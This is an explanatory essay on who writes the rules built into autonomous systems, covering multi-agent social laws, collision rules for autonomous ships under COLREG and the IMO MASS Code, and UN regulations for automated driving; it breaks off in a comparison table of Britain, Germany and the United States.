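# Who writes the rules built into interacting autonomous machines

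## What is a hard-coded norm, and who counts as its author?

Driverless cars, autonomous ships, trading programs and online AI assistants act among other machines and people whose moves they do not control. Computer scientists call each of these systems an agent, meaning something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them without step-by-step human direction. Several agents in one environment form a multi-agent system. To keep agents from getting in one another's way, people build rules into the software, such as which side to pass on, how far to stay back and which one waits at a crossing. Often several people in different institutions each write part of the same rule.

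A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do in a given situation. Balke and colleagues explain in the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, that norms usually have a conditional form, in which a situation triggers the norm and something then follows. Hildebrandt, in *Legal Norm*, gives legal norms the same if-then form and contrasts them with physical regularities such as apples falling. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates the constraints of an agent's physical environment from the norms of its social one. For example, a car can physically drive through a red light but not through a wall.

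A hard-coded norm is a norm that developers or operators fix in a machine's software, so that the machine does not decide for itself whether to adopt it. For example, a ship's collision-avoidance program with a built-in passing rule cannot choose whether to follow that rule. Much of the research on norms for software starts from the opposite assumption. *Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2007), from a Dagstuhl research seminar, defines its subject as systems whose agents can decide whether to follow the norms.

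Agents that meet repeatedly can also fall into a pattern that nobody wrote. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the usual term, emergent behaviour, for what arises from the interaction of components and cannot be deduced from any one of them. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) studied agents that keep choosing whichever action has earned them the most so far, and proved that in a certain class of games the whole population ends up acting alike. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ashery and colleagues in which groups of language models arrived at shared names for things without anyone assigning the names.

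Robots that all happen to pass on the right have only a habit. It becomes a norm once they, or their owners, expect it of one another and treat a robot on the left as being at fault. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticises research on language-model agents for taking convergent behaviour as proof of a norm without measuring any expectations. Passing on the right becomes a hard-coded norm when a developer writes it into the robots' program.

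### Two vehicles meet head-on

Suppose two vehicles approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep to its own right or to its own left. If both keep right they pass safely, and if both keep left they also pass safely. If one keeps right and the other left, they end up on the same side of the road and collide. Shoham and Tennenholtz give the standard payoffs for a game of this kind, 1 to each agent when the choices match and −1 to each when they do not:

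| | Second vehicle keeps right | Second vehicle keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **First vehicle keeps right** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **First vehicle keeps left** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists have several standards for choosing an action, but none of them helps the vehicles choose between right and left. A cautious agent compares the worst outcome of each option, but both are −1. An agent looking for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would regret given the other's, finds two. Both are efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one vehicle better off without making the other worse off. Cleverer planning doesn't help either, because the payoff table is symmetrical between right and left. If each vehicle tosses a coin, they collide half the time.

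Something outside the payoff table has to break the tie, such as a message between the vehicles, a precedent known to both, or an authority. Shoham and Tennenholtz mention two such authorities, a government in a human society and a system administrator in an electronic one. Either can restrict everyone to a single action. Each of the two possible restrictions raises the payoff an agent can guarantee itself from −1 to 1, so agents have an excellent reason to want a rule but no reason to prefer either one.

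The head-on case is unusual because both vehicles do equally well whichever side the rule picks. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, describes a case where the parties prefer different rules, the control of property in a marriage. If only the woman owns the property, she gets 5 and the man gets 1. If only the man owns it, the payoffs reverse. Joint ownership gives each of them 3, and failure to agree gives both nothing. Both therefore do better under any agreed rule than under none, but they disagree about which rule is best. A road junction presents a similar conflict, because one vehicle has to wait for the other.

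In Young's model no one writes the rule. People propose whichever arrangement seems most likely to suit them, given others' recent proposals, and occasionally they deviate. Over the long run joint ownership prevails most of the time, because under an unequal arrangement it takes few deviations to get the side with a payoff of 1 to try something else. The model is highly simplified, as Young says. But a party that writes and installs the rule in advance faces no such pressure towards an equal arrangement, which is one reason to care who that party is.

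### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) is the standard source for the idea of settling these matters before the machines start running. Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind a project to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One programmer could in principle script every robot, but would have to redo the work whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, everyone could program freely and let the robots negotiate, or appeal to a central controller, whenever two were about to collide. With many robots, that could mean negotiating at almost every step.

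Their proposal lies between these extremes. A designer fixes a set of restrictions in advance, called a "social law", which every programmer obeys and can rely on the others to obey. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate. Formally, a social law is a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and a condition under which agents may not take that action. The law is "useful" if an agent can always find a permitted plan that is certain to take it from any state that matters to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

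How much the designer dictates can greatly affect how far robots have to travel. Shoham and Tennenholtz consider robots on a square grid, where two robots on the same point have collided. Under their simplest law, every robot follows one fixed snaking route through all the points. This prevents collisions without sensors, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot may have to travel 9,999 steps to reach the point just behind it. A second law sets one-way lanes and priority at junctions but lets robots plan their own routes. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take 100 steps on an empty grid takes roughly 300 at most under this law. The law's author has to assume that every robot has the hardware to detect others one step away, because the law doesn't work otherwise.

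Moses and Tennenholtz, in *Artificial Social Systems*, call the search for the right amount of restriction the "golden mean" problem. A law has to stop agents from wrecking each other's plans while leaving each agent enough freedom to make plans. They add that a situation usually has many acceptable laws, and that the ideal law for one agent may be undesirable for another. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, suggest choosing the useful law with the fewest constraints. This is a sensible criterion, but it would not determine whether agents should keep to the right or the left.

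The scheme's weak point is that it depends on obedience, which Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed, leaving open what rogue agents would do to the system. Tennenholtz returned to the problem in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (1998), arguing that if each agent has a different designer, some laws will be irrational to follow. The keep-right rule doesn't have this problem, because a vehicle that breaks it crashes. The problem does arise in a game where two agents get 1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with −3. A law requiring cooperation makes both better off than mutual defection, but each designer would gain by building an agent that defects.

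### Preventing a violation or punishing it

Regimentation makes violating a norm impossible by design, while enforcement leaves violations possible but detects and penalizes them. Balke and colleagues illustrate regimentation with a station gate that opens only for a valid train ticket. An inspector who fines passengers without tickets would be an example of enforcement.

Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, argue that a constraint an agent cannot break looks less like a norm than like a physical law such as the conservation of energy. On that view, "hard-coded norm" is close to a contradiction. The objection is fair when applied to the machine, but it overlooks the people who wrote the rule, who could have written a different one and can answer for their choice. Noriega and colleagues themselves treat software agents in commerce as representatives of people, and hold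 that the regulations apply to those people.

The same rule can be regimented at one level and enforced at another. A car programmed never to command a speed above the limit has no choice about complying, but its manufacturer could have left the cap out and risked a penalty.

Regimentation blocks violations even when they are justified. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of an emergency in which an agent ought to drive faster than the speed limit, which a hard cap would prevent. Regimentation also works only on what the software controls. Noriega and colleagues observe that a bank's system can make an overdrawn account impossible but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, software can limit a car's throttle but has much less control over the gap ahead, which another driver can close at any moment.

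Enforcement requires someone to notice violations and someone to respond to them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a persistent bottleneck in systems where observers see only part of what happens. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) lists the traditional enforcers as a single authority, a subset of agents with police powers, and the agents themselves.

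Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, treats the choice between the two as a decision about system architecture. In this design, a program checks the agents' commands before they reach a building's heating or other equipment, and blocks any that break the rules, no matter who built the agent. Ghoroghi concedes that the checker is itself a model and can be wrong, so somebody must audit it and give recourse to those it wrongly blocks. Regimentation therefore still needs an accountable author, and whoever writes the checker becomes an additional one.

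### Four places where a norm gets an author

One short rule for a car following another on a motorway is "keep a safe distance". People make choices in at least four places when they turn that phrase into a working program.

Legislators or treaty negotiators choose the legal text. Balke and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher G. H. von Wright, note that a complete prescription indicates who it applies to, what act it covers, in which circumstances, and whether the act is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. "Keep a safe distance" is far from complete by this standard. Its authors impose a duty but leave others to decide its extent.

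Someone must then interpret what the gap has to be safe against. The rule could mean that the follower must be able to stop in time if the car ahead brakes as hard as the follower can. It could also mean that the follower must be able to stop in time even if the car ahead halts instantly, as it might on hitting something. Suppose both cars travel at 108 km/h, and the follower takes one second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second each second. It needs a gap of 30 metres on the first reading and 105 metres on the second. The words of the rule fit both readings, so a court, a regulator, a standards committee or a company's lawyers might choose between them.

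Somebody must also set the threshold, the number at which the rule starts or stops applying. Even on the milder reading, 30 metres is enough only if the two cars brake equally well. An engineer who assumes that the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the follower at only 6, will calculate a gap of about 49 metres. The engineer chooses that assumption without a vote by legislators, and few passengers will ever hear of it.

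The remaining choice is the priority order, which determines which rule gives way when a machine cannot obey them all. If a third car cuts into the gap, the follower can restore its distance by braking hard, which may endanger the car behind, or by changing lanes across a solid line. It can also accept a shorter gap for a while. The choice of gap affects how often the machine needs this ranking, because a developer who picks the 105-metre gap for dense traffic invites other drivers to fill it constantly.

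Even the toy grid of Shoham and Tennenholtz contains all four. In words, its junction rule is "first come, first served." The designers took "come" to mean reaching a point near the junction and set that point one step away. They also decided that when two robots arrive together, the one moving along a column goes first, though giving priority to the one moving along a row would presumably have worked as well.

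An author here is anyone who chooses between options and thereby changes what the machine does. Sometimes one organisation makes all of these choices. Noriega and colleagues describe "hard-wired" systems, such as eBay and PayPal, in which the owner issues and maintains the rules of interaction. For cars and ships, different bodies usually make the choices, so no single body writes the whole rule.

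If a company uses machine learning to train a driving model on recordings of human drivers, the car will keep some typical distance that no one picked, which is closer to a habit than to a hard-coded norm. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, draw the same contrast between older software agents, which run on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, and agents built on language models, whose behaviour comes largely from training. If the car company adds a minimum distance that overrides the driving model, that minimum is a hard-coded norm and the company is its author.

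### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

Rule-makers can decide how much of a norm's authorship to leave to the machine's builder. A prescriptive rule fixes the means, such as staying at least 50 metres behind the vehicle in front. A goal-based rule sets a result, such as being able to stop without hitting that vehicle, and lets the builder choose how to achieve it.

An inspector can check the prescriptive version with a measuring device, and every builder knows what it requires. But 50 metres is far too much in a traffic jam and too little on ice, and it may make no sense for a vehicle with better brakes than the rule's drafters imagined. The goal-based version handles all of these cases, which makes it attractive for technology that is still changing. However, the company that builds the machine then largely decides what the rule means and where to set the threshold, and an inspector has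 to judge the company's reasoning instead of taking a measurement.

Goal-based rules also have trouble with the head-on case. "Pass oncoming vehicles without colliding" is a good goal, and one builder could meet it by making all its vehicles keep right, while another could make all its vehicles keep left. Each could confirm this by testing its own vehicles against one another. But the first time vehicles from the two fleets met, they would crash.

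## Who writes the collision rules for autonomous ships?

Ships had written rules about which side to pass on long before anyone planned a ship without a crew. Seafarers' customs are older still. Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, trace one of them to the Code of Hammurabi, under which ships that could manoeuvre easily kept clear of ships that could not. In 1840 Trinity House, a London corporation of mariners, wrote rules for the new steamships that required steamers to pass each other port side to port side (port is a ship's left). Parliament made the rules law in the Steam Navigation Act of 1846.

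A British statute did not bind foreign captains, so governments had to agree on international rules. By 1864 more than 30 countries had adopted a common set from the British and French governments, according to Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel's *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (2022). The present version is COLREG, the 1972 convention on preventing collisions at sea, which took effect in 1977. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, administers it, and governments negotiate amendments in the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee.

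A body of mariners thus wrote the rules first, then a parliament, and then many governments together. All of them wrote for human readers and relied on those readers' judgement. For example, COLREG holds a ship's master and crew to "the ordinary practice of seamen" without defining it.

### Give-way and stand-on ships

COLREG distinguishes three encounters between engine-driven ships that can see each other:

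| Encounter | Duty |
|---|---|
| Head-on | Both ships turn to starboard and pass port side to port side |
| Crossing | The ship that has the other on its starboard side keeps clear and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead |
| Overtaking | The overtaking ship keeps clear |

In the crossing and overtaking cases, the ship that must keep clear is the give-way vessel, and the other is the stand-on vessel. The give-way vessel has to take early and substantial action. The stand-on vessel has to hold its course and speed, because the other ship plans its manoeuvre around them. For example, if the give-way vessel in a crossing turns to starboard to pass behind the other ship, a stand-on vessel that tries to help by turning to port heads into the give-way vessel's new path.

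The duty to stand on weakens as the ships get closer. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, and must manoeuvre once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself.

When two ships cross, one has to lose time, as at a road junction. COLREG decides which one by position. Over many voyages, a ship will have others on its starboard side about as often as on its port side, so the burden evens out. COLREG also ranks vessels by type, and the burden from that ranking does not even out. Ships under engine generally keep clear of sailing vessels, vessels engaged in fishing, and vessels that cannot manoeuvre normally.

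So how the rules classify an autonomous ship matters a good deal. Miyoshi and colleagues cite an account of a United States advisory council on navigation safety that proposed counting unmanned vessels operating autonomously as "restricted" in their ability to manoeuvre. Ordinary engine-driven ships would then have had to keep out of their way. Miyoshi and colleagues object that an autonomous ship shouldn't get this status unless it really does manoeuvre badly. Of the 130 seafarers and pilots they surveyed, 81.5% would treat an autonomous ship as an ordinary engine-driven ship.

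### How the IMO wrote the MASS Code

The IMO's committee began considering autonomous ships in 2017. In May 2026 it adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) through resolution MSC.595(111). The Code covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including ships that still carry a crew. Governments have been able to apply it voluntarily since 1 July 2026, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 2030 as the target for adopting a mandatory version.

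Working groups did much of the drafting, both between and during the committee's sessions. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) describes the last stages. A working group under Charles McHardy of the Marshall Islands met for a week in autumn 2025, mainly to settle provisions on the people who operate these ships. McHardy and the IMO's staff then checked the terminology, an expert reviewed the goal-based chapters, and the staff combined everything into one base text. During the May session, another working group finished that text, using papers from member States and observer organisations.

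Few delegations wrote those papers. The United Kingdom proposed changes to the preamble and the definitions. It also joined Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the International Association of Classification Societies in reviewing the whole draft for gaps and inconsistencies. Classification societies are private organisations that set technical standards for ships and check that ships meet them. Russia proposed changes for readability. China drafted the certificate forms, and the classification societies and the United Kingdom commented on them. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, submitted a paper on how to run the trial period after adoption. It asked for standardised data, strict timelines and a search for barriers to the technology's uptake.

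Classification societies proposed wording for the Code, and a flag State (the country where a ship is registered) may authorise one to certify ships under it. Their experience is a good reason to consult them. But they also earn fees from the shipowners and builders whose ships they inspect, so they have a commercial interest in requirements that their clients can meet.

Delegations generally supported finishing the Code, though some had reservations. The Cook Islands complained that the draft paid too little attention to the human element, and asked how the IMO would secure a just transition to other work for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. IMO also lists an unattributed warning that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. Another delegation wanted the preamble to stress liability, and reiterated its right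 to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

The papers on the draft dealt with clarity, consistency and forms. Neither they nor these reservations concerned what a ship should do when it meets another ship. One view in the discussion was that the text was already mature and needed only editorial work. A government that lacked experts on navigation software during the earlier rounds could therefore change little in the navigation chapter by May 2026. The capacity problem affects who writes the rules as well as who can supervise ships under them.

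### What the Code requires of collision-avoidance software

Navigation falls under Part III of the Code, the goal-based part. Each of its chapters starts with a goal and then lists functional requirements. Many requirements come with "expected performances", which a designer can meet to show compliance. The goal of Chapter 16 is to provide for safe navigation, and section 16.2 requires ships to comply with COLREG.

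Section 16.4.3 deals with collisions. In the text that IMO annexed to the committee's report, a navigation system should ensure that there is a means to act "in accordance with COLREG". Three expected performances follow:

- Decisions to change course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits.
- Any avoiding action should rest on an assessment of the risk and of the action needed.
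- The action should not create another situation with an intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the marine environment.

Elsewhere the drafters define an intolerable risk as neither "negligible nor tolerable", which is little help to a programmer. The section gives no distances, angles or times. It also doesn't formalise COLREG, which would mean translating the rules from ordinary language into conditions that a computer can test. A builder who wants to know when a give-way vessel must start its turn will find only "early" in COLREG and "timely" in the Code.

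The drafters intended the Code to be technology-neutral and to avoid unintended barriers to new systems. A single distance also wouldn't suit both a loaded tanker and a small coastal ship. But someone has to choose a distance, or a method for calculating one, before the ship sails.

The Code also allows chapters of Part III to be waived if the flag State's authority, called the Administration, agrees. The waiver depends on the ship's functions and intended operation, and an obvious use is for a ship whose crew still navigates it in the ordinary way. An Administration can waive the Code's additional requirements, including the three expected performances above, but the ship must still follow COLREG, which binds ships independently of the voluntary Code. The Code doesn't list any chapters that an Administration must always apply.

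### What builders and flag States decide

The party seeking approval, which the Code calls the Submitter, will often be a builder or owner. It prepares a "concept of operations", a document that sets out what the ship does, where, and within which limits. The Code's guidance on this document suggests a limit on traffic density, such as no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, and the Submitter proposes the value of X.

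The Submitter also prepares a risk assessment, a plan for testing the ship, and an analysis of any deviations from existing regulations. The Administration and the Submitter agree on the criteria for judging the ship. IMO's general standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". An Administration can also accept a different approval process.

Suppose a builder programs its ships to begin a give-way manoeuvre at four nautical miles. Governments wrote the duty to act early, but the builder chose the distance and perhaps tested it in simulated encounters. A classification society may have examined the tests, and the Administration accepted the result. The Administration could have insisted on six miles, which makes it a co-author of the threshold, but only if its staff understood the software well enough to question the builder's choice. Another flag State could accept three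 miles for a similar ship and still comply with section 16.4.3.

Under the Code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, though possibly from an office on shore, and it must be possible to override the navigation system immediately. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in an advanced draft, which defines autonomous functions as working without human intervention but also requires people to oversee them and stand ready to take over. Friedman therefore doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist in practice under the Code.

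The builder is still partly the author of the collision rules when a master can intervene, because the ship follows the program whenever the master does nothing. A master on shore who sees a ship holding its course also has to know when the program is set to turn it. Otherwise, the master can't tell whether the program will turn the ship late or has failed to turn it.

### Should governments rewrite COLREG for machines?

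Critics of the present text make two complaints. The first is that COLREG assumes there are people on board. Rule 5 requires a look-out "by sight and hearing", and Rule 2 refers to the ordinary practice of seamen. Miyoshi and colleagues quote a 2018 position paper in which the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, concluded that autonomous and unsupervised ships would break Rule 2 as it stands. They also quote the legal scholar Swain, who interpreted the rules more leniently. He found that no rule categorically requires a crew on board, provided that one reads some rules broadly and sometimes relies on a remote operator.

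The IMO examined this question in a scoping exercise that ended in May 2021. It sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy and considered what each would require of existing treaties. The Marshall Islands reviewed COLREG with support from China, Japan, Singapore, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Hannaford and colleagues summarise the outcome:

| Degree | How the ship operates | Suggested treatment of COLREG |
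|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seafarers on board, some functions automated | Interpret the rules or accept equivalents |
| 2 | Remote control, seafarers on board | Interpret, amend or both |
| 3 | Remote control, no seafarers on board | Interpret, amend or both |
| 4 | The ship's own system makes the decisions | Amend |

The exercise identified COLREG as a high priority. It found gaps in the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person", the rules on watchkeeping, and the terminology. Even for the two highest degrees of autonomy, it recommended keeping as much of COLREG's existing content as possible. The MASS Code has since filled some of these gaps, such as where the master may be, but a voluntary code cannot amend a convention.

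The other complaint is that COLREG has too few numbers. Porathe, a researcher whom both surveys of seafarers cite, points out that a programmer has to decide when to act "early" as well as which action to take. If the treaty included numbers, governments would set the threshold, and it would be the same for every ship. Porathe also recognises that the numbers would not suit all situations.

In early 2021, Hannaford and colleagues asked 223 licensed deck officers to compare the original wording of each rule with an amended version and choose one or rate them as equal. One amendment defined a risk of collision as passing within half a nautical mile, with six minutes to go until the closest point. Another required course changes of at least 15 degrees. More experienced officers were slightly more open to changing the rules. Based on the results, Hannaford and colleagues recommend minor changes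 to terms and definitions but no quantified rules, and they consider this recommendation consistent with the IMO's exercise.

This is weaker evidence against numbers than it appears. Two or three experts helped choose the figures, and the officers could vote only on those, though they could comment in a text box. An officer who thought half a mile was far too close would probably have voted for the original wording, even if they would have accepted a larger distance.

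Miyoshi and colleagues asked the question more openly, and the answers were more evenly split. Of their 130 respondents, 56.2% saw no need for a numerical standard for acting "in ample time", and 43.8% wanted one. Those who wanted one suggested distances that included 6, 8 and 12 miles, and nobody suggested 2 miles or less. Yet one of the amendments in the other survey had the give-way vessel act at 2 miles in open water, following general guidance from the Nautical Institute, a professional body. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close half a mile every minute, so they would meet in 4 minutes from 2 miles apart and in 24 minutes from 12 miles apart.

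Neither survey used a random sample. Miyoshi and colleagues drew most of their respondents from two shipping companies and a pilots' association, while Hannaford and colleagues recruited through professional networks and personal contacts. Both surveys took place five years before the Code. Still, they found fairly consistently that seafarers would rather keep the rules in words.

However, if the treaty contains no numbers, builders choose them, and other seafarers may not know what they are. Respondents to the survey by Miyoshi and colleagues seem to have seen this problem, since 96.2% wanted autonomous ships to identify themselves by a radio signal and 71.5% wanted to know the design guidelines for their programs. The IMO could compromise by leaving COLREG in words and publishing an agreed interpretation for software, with different distances for different ships and waters. This would fit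 the scoping exercise's advice for the first three degrees, and the interpretation would be easier to revise than a treaty. But governments would still have to agree on the distances, and experienced seafarers disagree about them.

Fog creates a problem that better numbers would not solve. The give-way and stand-on duties apply only when each ship can see the other. In restricted visibility a different rule applies, and neither ship has the right to stand on. If an autonomous ship detects a conventional ship through fog and its program treats detection as sight, it may hold its course as the stand-on vessel while the officer on the other ship, who sees nothing, follows the restricted-visibility rule.

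Miyoshi and colleagues conclude that the fog rule should govern both ships, as it already does when only one of two conventional ships has radar. About 65% of their respondents thought the existing text covers the situation. At one company, though, 68.6% of non-Japanese seafarers wanted a revision, compared with 12.8% of their Japanese colleagues, so the answer rule-makers get depends heavily on which seafarers they consult. Meanwhile, builders have to decide whether an infrared image counts as seeing the other ship.

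## Who writes the traffic rules for self-driving cars?

At sea, one organisation is responsible for both the rules for meeting another ship and the safety requirements for building one, but on land different bodies write the two sets of rules. Road traffic law governs conduct, such as speed limits, which side to drive on and who goes first at a junction. Vehicle regulation governs what a company may sell, including the brakes and lamps. The two had little need to overlap when a person drove, because the driver learned the traffic rules and the car only had to respond to the pedals and the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. It has no driver to learn the rules, so the company that makes it has to build traffic law into the product.

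### The conventions behind national traffic codes

Governments coordinate traffic law through two treaties, the 1949 Geneva Convention and the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Germany and the United Kingdom belong to the Vienna Convention, while the United States belongs only to the Geneva Convention. The Vienna Convention is meant to make traffic safer and easier "through the adoption of uniform traffic rules" (preamble, reproduced in Qanoon's *Convention on Road Traffic*, 2020).

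That uniformity has limits. Article 10 lets each country choose between driving on the left and the right, as long as it makes the same choice across its whole road network, with a small exception for transit roads. This solves the head-on problem inside a country but not at a border. Article 13 tells a following driver to leave enough room "to avoid collision if the vehicle in front should suddenly slow down or stop". This is more informative than "keep a safe distance", but it still doesn't specify a distance. National legislators write their own codes along these lines.

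The Vienna Convention also requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in 2022, Article 34 *bis*, counts this requirement as met if an ADS complies with national vehicle regulations and national law on its operation. The exemption applies only in the country whose rules the ADS meets. The treaty now allows for driverless cars, but governments added no rules to it on how those cars should drive.

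The UN also separates the two subjects. Its Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety handles the traffic conventions, while its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) handles vehicles. In September 2025, a Chinese delegate presented research to a WP.29 working party on whether ADS obey traffic rules. An American delegate who co-chaired the traffic forum's group on ADS then invited China to present the work there too. The session report is in *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

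### Who wrote the UN regulations of June 2026?

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADS), in two parallel texts. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the forum works under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. These members use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone can sell it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. It is a common standard, and each government decides whether and how to put it into national law. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own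 vehicles.

The drafting took about five years and involved governments, the car industry and standards organisations, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety agency. Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the global text. An informal group on ADS did most of the writing and reported to GRVA, a working party of officials and technical experts, which passed the drafts to WP.29.

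Only governments vote on the regulations, but carmakers helped shape the drafts. Their international association, OICA, welcomed the drafts in January 2026 as the basis for certifying ADS, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). In October, OICA became joint secretary of a new UN workshop on applying the regulations, alongside the TÜV Association, whose members are paid to test and certify vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Three governments chair the workshop and the secretaries provide only administrative support, but both associations will hear early how authorities intend to interpret the rules. Few pedestrian or cyclist groups have the staff to follow such meetings.

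Outsiders can sometimes put an item on the agenda. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Duties towards other road users depend on this definition. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records the reply that the draft already listed animal behaviours alongside those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts also questioned whether an ADS should have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to return to the proposal in July, after the vote.

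UN Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in law in early December 2026, although the announcements in June had implied that its legal position was more settled. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the new rules were expected to be in force in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) did not send governments the formal notice for this regulation until 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The global text needed no such waiting period, but it does not bind manufacturers until a government writes it into national law.

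### How much the UN texts leave to local law

Both texts require an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and to comply with traffic law, but neither contains a traffic code. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes some of the draft's general duties, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use, and must keep monitoring the vehicles after it sells them.

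The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, applies national traffic law to driverless vehicles in one sentence: "The ADS shall comply with traffic rules of the country of operation". This brings in a country's entire traffic code, and the manufacturer has to work out how that code applies to a machine. The regulation also preserves the right of member states to regulate how such vehicles circulate.

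Most of the United States permits a right turn at a red light after a full stop, but New York City forbids it unless a sign allows it. In Germany, a driver may make the turn only where a green arrow sign is mounted beside the light. In Britain, where traffic keeps left, a right turn crosses the oncoming lane, and a driver must wait for green. A company that wants to operate in all these places needs several versions of the rule and a map or camera that lets the car identify which one applies.

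Some rules also depend on the hour, the day or the type of vehicle. At a GRVA session in January 2023, an expert from the standards organisation ISO asked how an automated vehicle was supposed to know them all (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023). One option is for road authorities to publish their traffic rules as data that vehicles can read. Manufacturers would then not have to collect the rules, but somebody at the authority would have to decide how to express each one, and a mistake in the file would reach every car that used it.

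Under the 1958 agreement, when an authority in one country approves a vehicle, the other members accept the approval. This works well for headlamps, which are equally bright in every country, but an approval authority has little expertise in foreign traffic codes. It can check that the manufacturer has a sound process for finding and encoding those codes, but this doesn't show that the car gives way correctly at a foreign junction.

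China's government has done more of the work of translating traffic rules for machines itself. A research institute under the Ministry of Public Security split driving into 12 core tasks and wrote 398 criteria for judging whether an automated driving system obeys traffic rules in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. China was already using the results in a pilot project in 2025. Criteria like these let a state body decide much of what each rule means for a machine. Manufacturers have less discretion and more certainty, but they can also end up designing cars just to pass the tests.

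### The guidance document

WP.29 has a separate Guidance and Interpretation Document to help interpret the regulations' broad duties. It sets passages of the regulations beside explanations and examples. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it supports the requirements "without introducing new obligations". GRVA sent a version to WP.29 for its November 2026 session, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

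The document formally creates no duties, but its wording can decide what an existing duty covers. For example, UN Regulation No. 185 has a paragraph about unreasonable disruption of traffic. On a strict reading, a car could breach it by joining a motorway, because drivers already there have to adjust their speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance that the United Kingdom proposed in April 2026. Under that guidance, a car may use a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait at a turn without violating the requirement, even though others have to adapt. Officials in a technical workshop produced this sensible wording.

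The guidance is much less definite about the "competent and careful human driver". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for that passage would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They may use a reference driver model, a standard for behaviour or a combination, and the proposal does not rank these options.

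The choice of data can change the result considerably. A company that compares its cars with all human drivers on the same roads, including those who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, will have a lower benchmark than a competitor that excludes those drivers. The proposal calls for appropriate selection of the data, but the manufacturer makes the selection, and the authority has to notice if it is too generous.

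An approval authority may also lack instructions for checking a duty. In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 have no assessment provision, while some assessment provisions match no requirement. A second phase of drafting is to deal with such problems by January 2029. Six co-chairs from different regions will run it, and the group will decide by consensus. This protects a government from being outvoted on its traffic habits, but it also lets a few delegations block clearer wording for a vague phrase.

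### Britain, Germany and the United States

National law determines how these responsibilities fall in practice:

| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes traffic rules? | Parliament and ministers, with some powers devolved | Mainly the federal government | States and cities |
| Who clears the vehicle? | Approval authority, then the transport minister under the 2024 Act | Federal Motor Transport Authority | The manufacturer, against federal standards |
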